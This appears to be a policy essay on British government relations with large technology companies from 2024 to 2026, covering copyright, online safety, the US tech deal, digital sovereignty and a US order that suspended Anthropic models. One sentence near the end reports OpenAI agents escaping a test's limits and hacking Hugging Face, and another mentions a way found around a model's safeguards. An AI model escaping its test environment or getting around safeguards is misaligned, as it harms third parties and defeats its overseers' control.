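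Kyle should not have made the offer, even if he never spoke to the CMA about Amazon. A diplomat can reasonably promise to put a foreign government's case to colleagues at home, but a minister who tells a company under investigation that he will take its side with the investigator weakens one of the few British bodies the company has reason to fear.

### Copyright as a test of influence

In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on whether AI developers could train their models on copyrighted works. It favoured letting them do so without permission unless the owner opted out. Musicians and writers, including Paul McCartney, Elton John and Kazuo Ishiguro, campaigned against the plan, and many people in the creative industries blamed Kyle for it.

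The argument that companies influenced policy starts with this first preference, which the government announced after six months of frequent meetings with Big Tech. At one meeting in July 2024, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed to act as a "sense check" on the government's work on AI opportunities, legislation and safety. Ministers also tried to block a House of Lords amendment to their data bill that would have made AI companies disclose which copyright works they used.

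Other facts are hard to reconcile with it. The Guardian's *Labour’s open door to big tech leaves critics crying foul* (2025) reported that Google and OpenAI had also opposed the plan. They presumably wanted looser rules, since some in the AI sector told the consultation that the opt-out was stricter than the law in other countries. In 2022 a Conservative government had proposed, then dropped, a broader exception with no opt-out, so the idea didn't originate in Kyle's meetings. Starmer had also made growth the test of every policy, which may have been reason enough for ministers to favour AI developers.

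The companies did not get their copyright exception. To end the dispute over the data bill, the government agreed to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government abandoned the opt-out as its preferred option and said it would not change the law until it was confident that reform would work. Only 3 per cent of respondents had backed the opt-out, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. Many of the 11,520 responses followed templates that campaigners had circulated, so the figure shows how well the creative industries had organised but does not measure public opinion.

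They had not won a disclosure law either. Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asked for one, and in August 2026 the government responded by promising to look at best practice. That October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to ministers in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026). She asked which minister was now responsible for the subject and when they would open a consultation, due that summer, on digital copies of people's voices and faces. The courts had not settled the law. In November, Getty Images, which had lost in the High Court the year before, asked the Court of Appeal to find the AI company Stability AI liable for infringement, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

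Access may have helped shape the government's first proposal, but a loud campaign by famous people with a clear grievance blocked it, at least for now. The delay does the companies little harm, though, because they can train their models in countries with looser rules and sell them in Britain.

### Where Kyle insisted on law

Kyle was firmer about online safety. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace its fact-checkers with notes written by users. In a BBC interview reported in LBC's *Tech giants must obey UK’s online safety laws, says minister* (2025), Kyle said that this was an American statement for American users, and that "the law of this land" had not changed. He said companies operating in Britain had to take down illegal content.

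Campaigners replied that the law was too weak. Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity named after a teenager who killed herself after seeing harmful content online, agreed that companies must follow British law but said the law could not deal with Meta's "bonfire of safety measures". Kyle called the law "uneven" and "unsatisfactory", blamed the Conservatives for removing its provisions on legal but harmful content, and said he was open-minded about changing it. But according to The Guardian, he was involved in weakening a Labour backbencher's proposal to ban addictive smartphone algorithms aimed at young teenagers.

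Kyle had inherited the Online Safety Act, along with Ofcom's powers to enforce it. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, which for Meta would have been about $16 billion in 2024. This power meant Kyle could refuse to bargain over whether companies should comply.

He had no such power over frontier AI, and he soon sounded less demanding about it. The day after he signed the Anthropic memorandum, he assured companies in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that government testing of their models was "not a barrier to market access". Three months earlier he had promised to make such testing compulsory. The two positions are compatible if companies must submit their models for testing but don't have to pass, though such testing would give a minister little leverage.

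The Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025. Its duties to protect children, including age checks for pornography, took effect on 25 July, four days after DSIT published its voluntary memorandum with OpenAI.

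## The dispute over sovereignty, September 2025 to December 2026

Keir Starmer reshuffled his cabinet in September 2025, moving Kyle to the business department and giving DSIT to Liz Kendall. Within a fortnight Britain had a technology agreement with another government, which overshadowed all of Kyle's memorandums with companies.

### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September, during Donald Trump's state visit. It is a non-binding plan for the two governments to work together on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. American companies announced investments in Britain alongside it, including $30 billion (£22 billion) from Microsoft and £5 billion from Alphabet, according to the House of Lords Library. The two governments did not promise that money and cannot make the companies spend it.

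In *Britain's Big Tech problem*, William Cullerne Bown (2025) doubted that the investments would do much for the country. He thought the companies were building only the data centres they needed for the services they planned to sell in Britain. He is probably right about their motive, but the location still matters because British courts and regulators have more power over a data centre in Britain than over one in Virginia.

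The United States suspended the deal in December 2025. It reportedly wanted changes to the Online Safety Act and to Britain's digital services tax, which takes 2 per cent of certain revenues from search engines, social media platforms and online marketplaces. It applies only to groups that earn more than £500 million a year from these activities worldwide and £25 million in Britain, so most of the money comes from American companies. The tax raised £380 million in 2021/22 and £808 million in 2024/25. Trump reportedly threatened Britain with a "big tariff" over the tax in April 2026, and in June he threatened 100 per cent tariffs on any country that imposed a digital services tax.

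Neither side has cancelled the deal. Kendall said in April that Britain remained committed to it, and in June the government told Parliament that ministers were still discussing the deal's joint projects with the US administration. Britain had kept both the tax and the Act.

This was statecraft in the ordinary sense, between two states arguing about the companies. A company that dislikes the tax has little reason to bargain with a British technology secretary when the American president will threaten tariffs on its behalf. Kyle had recognised some of this in December 2024, when he told MPs that he needed statecraft towards the United States as well as towards the companies, but that part of his argument got much less attention.

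### Who are their citizens?

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, attacked Kyle's idea in a debate on technology sovereignty on 10 March 2026. She told MPs that Kyle had wanted government to treat Big Tech as a state rather than a group of businesses, according to the transcript published by Westminster Brief. "If so, who are their citizens?" she asked. "Us?" She said that nobody had elected the companies and asked whether people were "just their serfs".

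Onwurah's paraphrase is stronger than Kyle's quoted words, which were about how to deal with the companies, not what they are. She may have been thinking of the hearing she chaired in December 2024, where Kyle compared dealing with the companies to dealing with foreign ministers.

Lawyers usually start from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, under which a state has a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Big Tech meets none of these criteria. Google has billions of users, but many of them also use Amazon and Apple, and they don't lose their nationality when they close an account. The companies own land and data centres, but these are all in countries whose police can enter with a warrant. They have boards and elaborate internal rules, but each company exists only because the law of an American state allows it to.

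Technology companies come closest to meeting the convention's criterion on relations with states, since they sign memorandums with ministers and Denmark sends them an ambassador. But that criterion requires the legal capacity to deal with other states as a state, for example by making treaties, and no technology company has that capacity.

Onwurah's question is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies are states. But a state doesn't need an elected ruler; Saudi Arabia, for example, has an unelected king. Her complaint that nobody had elected the companies was instead about whether they should have so much power, and it applies to Kyle's actual position as well as to her version of it.

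Most of her speech was about dependence. She said that AWS has 40 to 50 per cent of the British cloud market and Microsoft 30 per cent, while Crown Hosting, the supposedly sovereign alternative, hosts only 4 per cent of the government's older services. She also told MPs that Elon Musk had turned off Ukraine's Starlink satellite internet at a critical time in the war, an account that his company SpaceX disputes. A colleague on her committee suggested defining sovereign technology as technology that a foreign power could not switch off. Few systems would meet that definition, but a minister could check whether a system did.

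### Power without accountability

Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, had developed the complaint about unelected power two months before Kyle's interview, in her book *The Tech Coup*. By "coup" she means that democratic governments have lost power to technology companies, including little-known firms that make spyware or build data centres. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting the Tech Coup*, she asked where companies get the legitimacy to make fundamental decisions about national security or natural resources, and how anyone can hold them to account. She thought even the EU's new technology laws mostly addressed this problem indirectly, for example through competition rules.

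Private companies have done public work for centuries, and a government can accept this if it can inspect them and replace those that do badly. In Britain, Schaake's argument is strongest where replacing a supplier has become difficult. Onwurah's committee warned in May 2026 that public bodies depended on a few suppliers such as Microsoft, AWS and Palantir, and that long contracts and proprietary data formats made switching expensive. It called the government "worryingly comfortable" with this.

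Schaake wants parliaments to hire their own technical experts and to pass laws that set out principles and leave regulators to decide how to apply them to each new technology. This would deal with Kyle's complaint that legislation is too slow. Regulators with so much discretion would still negotiate with companies, but under a law that Parliament had passed.

Cullerne Bown worried that the laws themselves might come to matter less. In a banana republic, he wrote, the state has the legal form of a republic, but real power lies with American corporations, backed by a US government that considers the country part of its sphere of influence. He asked how far Britain's relations with Big Tech were falling into this pattern. The Montevideo test can't answer that question, because a country can meet all four criteria and still take orders from outside.

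Cullerne Bown's evidence was mostly about personal connections. He argued that politicians close to Tony Blair now held every post that mattered to Big Tech, with Kendall at DSIT and Kyle at the business department. Larry Ellison of the American software company Oracle had committed close to $400 million to Blair's institute. These connections are a reason for suspicion, but Cullerne Bown did not identify a decision that ministers would have made differently without them. The government also went against the companies when it kept the digital services tax and later dropped its preferred copyright exception.

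A more specific example came in 2026, when Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan and used to advise the prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying job at Anthropic. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's September letter to ministers, Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing from ARIA to Anthropic.

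### The government's answer

Onwurah followed up the March debate with written questions, and Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, replied on 15 April. Narayan (2026) wrote that the UK "does not regard, nor seek to treat, technology companies as sovereign states". He accepted that the scale of some companies "may require a strategic and coordinated approach", but said they remained private businesses without sovereign authority. Parliament sets the laws they must follow in Britain, and independent regulators enforce them. He likened the government's dealings with them to those it has with "other major economic actors". The aim, he wrote, was a more secure country with more growth and innovation, but not at the expense of British interests, democratic accountability or the rule of law.

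Narayan did not mention Kyle or statecraft. He rejected the idea that companies have the status of states, but Kyle had not proposed this. Narayan did not deny that companies have great bargaining power. A "strategic and coordinated approach" could include almost everything Kyle did.

His best evidence was the work of the competition regulator, the CMA, under Britain's new digital markets law. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search and search advertising, and gave Apple and Google the same status in mobile platforms. Designation allows the CMA to set rules for how a company treats its customers and rivals, and to fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking them. It is not a finding that the company has broken the law. Britain could not impose such rules or fines on France, so the designations support Narayan on the companies'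 status.

They say less about how much control Britain has in practice. By the time of the letter, Apple and Google had begun to carry out commitments on their mobile platforms, but Narayan did not expect remedies in search until later in the year. The first results therefore came from commitments the companies made under the threat of binding rules. That is a reasonable way to regulate, and quite close to statecraft. Narayan added that ministers had given the CMA a "clear steer" to use its powers collaboratively and proportionately. The CMA had also announced an investigation into whether Microsoft's business software should have the same status.

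Narayan was less reassuring about dependence. Onwurah had raised American laws such as the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies even if they store it abroad. Narayan replied that Britain had assessed these laws before approving certain transfers of personal data to the United States. Four weeks earlier, however, his fellow minister Ian Murray had told Parliament that DSIT had made no central assessment of what the CLOUD Act meant for the government's own data. Both statements can be true, but they leave Onwurah's concern about public data largely unanswered. Narayan also described a new team that would find out where public services depend on particular suppliers, which suggests ministers did not yet know.

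### Kendall's search for leverage

Narayan took technology sovereignty to mean having enough "strategic leverage" to be sure of continued access to important technology. Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026) records him saying in the March debate that a country should first secure enough critical inputs, such as chips, then buy from a range of suppliers so that it can bargain with them, and eventually build the most important parts at home. When Onwurah asked whether large language models needed to be British, Narayan said there was no simple yes or no answer.

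Kendall set out a fuller policy on 28 April at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) said that five companies control 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier. She did not think Britain could or should build everything itself. She thought it would get more leverage by becoming "an indispensable partner", both by backing British AI companies in areas where the country was already strong and by working more closely with other middle powers, such as Germany, France, Canada and Japan.

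The main instrument was a £500 million fund called Sovereign AI, which also offers companies time on public supercomputers and fast-track visas for their staff. It had already invested in Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, one of the scientists behind DeepMind's success. Kendall also announced a plan for AI hardware, which the government launched in June with £1.1 billion of public and private investment. She calculated that 5 per cent of the future world market for AI chips would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue.

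Kyle had hoped to influence the companies by talking to them, and his main threat was to limit their access to the British market. Kendall wanted Britain to own things that other countries would miss if they lost them, and the diplomacy she described in her speech was mostly with governments. The two policies overlapped, since Kyle had also worried about relying on others and Kendall still welcomed foreign investment. She also promised that her approach would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

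Kendall had a better idea of where leverage comes from, but little money to create it. In 2024, Alphabet spent as much as the whole £500 million fund on research and development about every five days. Successful British companies also tend to end up with foreign owners. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of Arm, the chip designer that Kendall cited as proof of British strength in hardware. Ministers can block some takeovers under the National Security and Investment Act, but doing so would disappoint the founders and investors the fund is meant to attract.

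The alliances were also still modest. Her German example included a £6 million joint quantum project. The AI Security Institute was a more convincing source of influence, because it had tested an early Mythos model from Anthropic and confirmed that the model could find new cyber vulnerabilities, and many governments wanted that expertise.

### The American order of June 2026

The institute also tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release, but this did not protect Britain's access to them. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

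Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to ensure compliance. British users therefore lost access to them, as did Americans, but everyone kept Anthropic's other models. The order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

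Peers questioned the government four days later, in an exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister said Britain was in touch with the US government and monitoring the situation. One peer asked whether ministers had sought confirmation that the order would end if Anthropic fixed the problem. The minister replied that it was not for her to talk about American decisions on export controls.

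Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that by 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted its controls and Anthropic had restored access. British users went without the two models for less than three weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced similar restrictions, according to the House of Lords Library, and all three models became available again, reportedly with new limits to address security concerns.

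Anthropic publicly objected to the order, which a sovereign state could have refused, but obeyed it the same day. Kyle's memorandum with the company did not help, because Anthropic already wanted to restore access but lacked the power to do so. A British minister who wanted Fable 5 back needed to persuade the US commerce secretary. Americans lost the models too, so the order did not prove that Washington would use such controls to put pressure on Britain, but it did show that Washington could cut off Britain's access.

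Companies sometimes have more choice. Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost his Microsoft email account in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had stayed in contact with the court throughout and had never stopped serving the court as a whole. A company may have some freedom in how it carries out its government's orders, and a minister on good terms with its managers can ask them to use it. Musk made the Starlink decision himself, if Onwurah's account is right. A minister has to work out each time who is deciding, and thinking of the company as a state makes this harder, because states do not normally take orders from another government.

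### The end of Kyle's department

Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's rights online, opened a House of Lords debate on technology and national sovereignty on 23 July. According to her website, she argued that the technology sector had undermined British sovereignty politically, economically, technologically and strategically. Like Kendall, she wanted Britain to build leverage from its own assets. Lords Whips (2026) listed Lord Drayson, who had asked Kyle about "sovereign capability" in November 2024, as a planned speaker.

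Andy Burnham had become prime minister three days earlier, and he was already breaking up DSIT. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, online safety to Lisa Nandy's culture department, and science to Jonathan Reynolds's business department. Narayan became the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*, 2026).

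Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, told the Lords that the technology industry was largely dismayed. His more serious objection, in his speech in *Digital and Technology Policy*, was that the same office would now both test AI and encourage the rest of government to use it. He also asked ministers to use one definition of sovereignty consistently and to decide which dependencies they would tolerate.

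The new arrangement removes one of Kyle's difficulties, because the minister who courts technology investors no longer runs online safety policy. But as Holmes pointed out, it creates a similar conflict inside the Cabinet Office. A company with several interests in Britain must also now deal with three departments and may be able to choose the friendliest.

Burnham promoted the minister who had written that companies are not sovereign states, and his government still wants to agree common standards with other countries before passing a dedicated AI law. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After this, in September, Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

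Kyle and Kendall both lost their posts on Burnham's first day, 20 July. Kendall left the government, and because her department is gone, there is no longer a technology secretary. Burnham sacked Kyle as business secretary, and Kyle is now a backbench MP. According to *Peter Kyle sacked, leaving SME late payment law without its champion* (Young, 2026), his main unfinished work was a bill to make large companies pay their small suppliers within 60 days.
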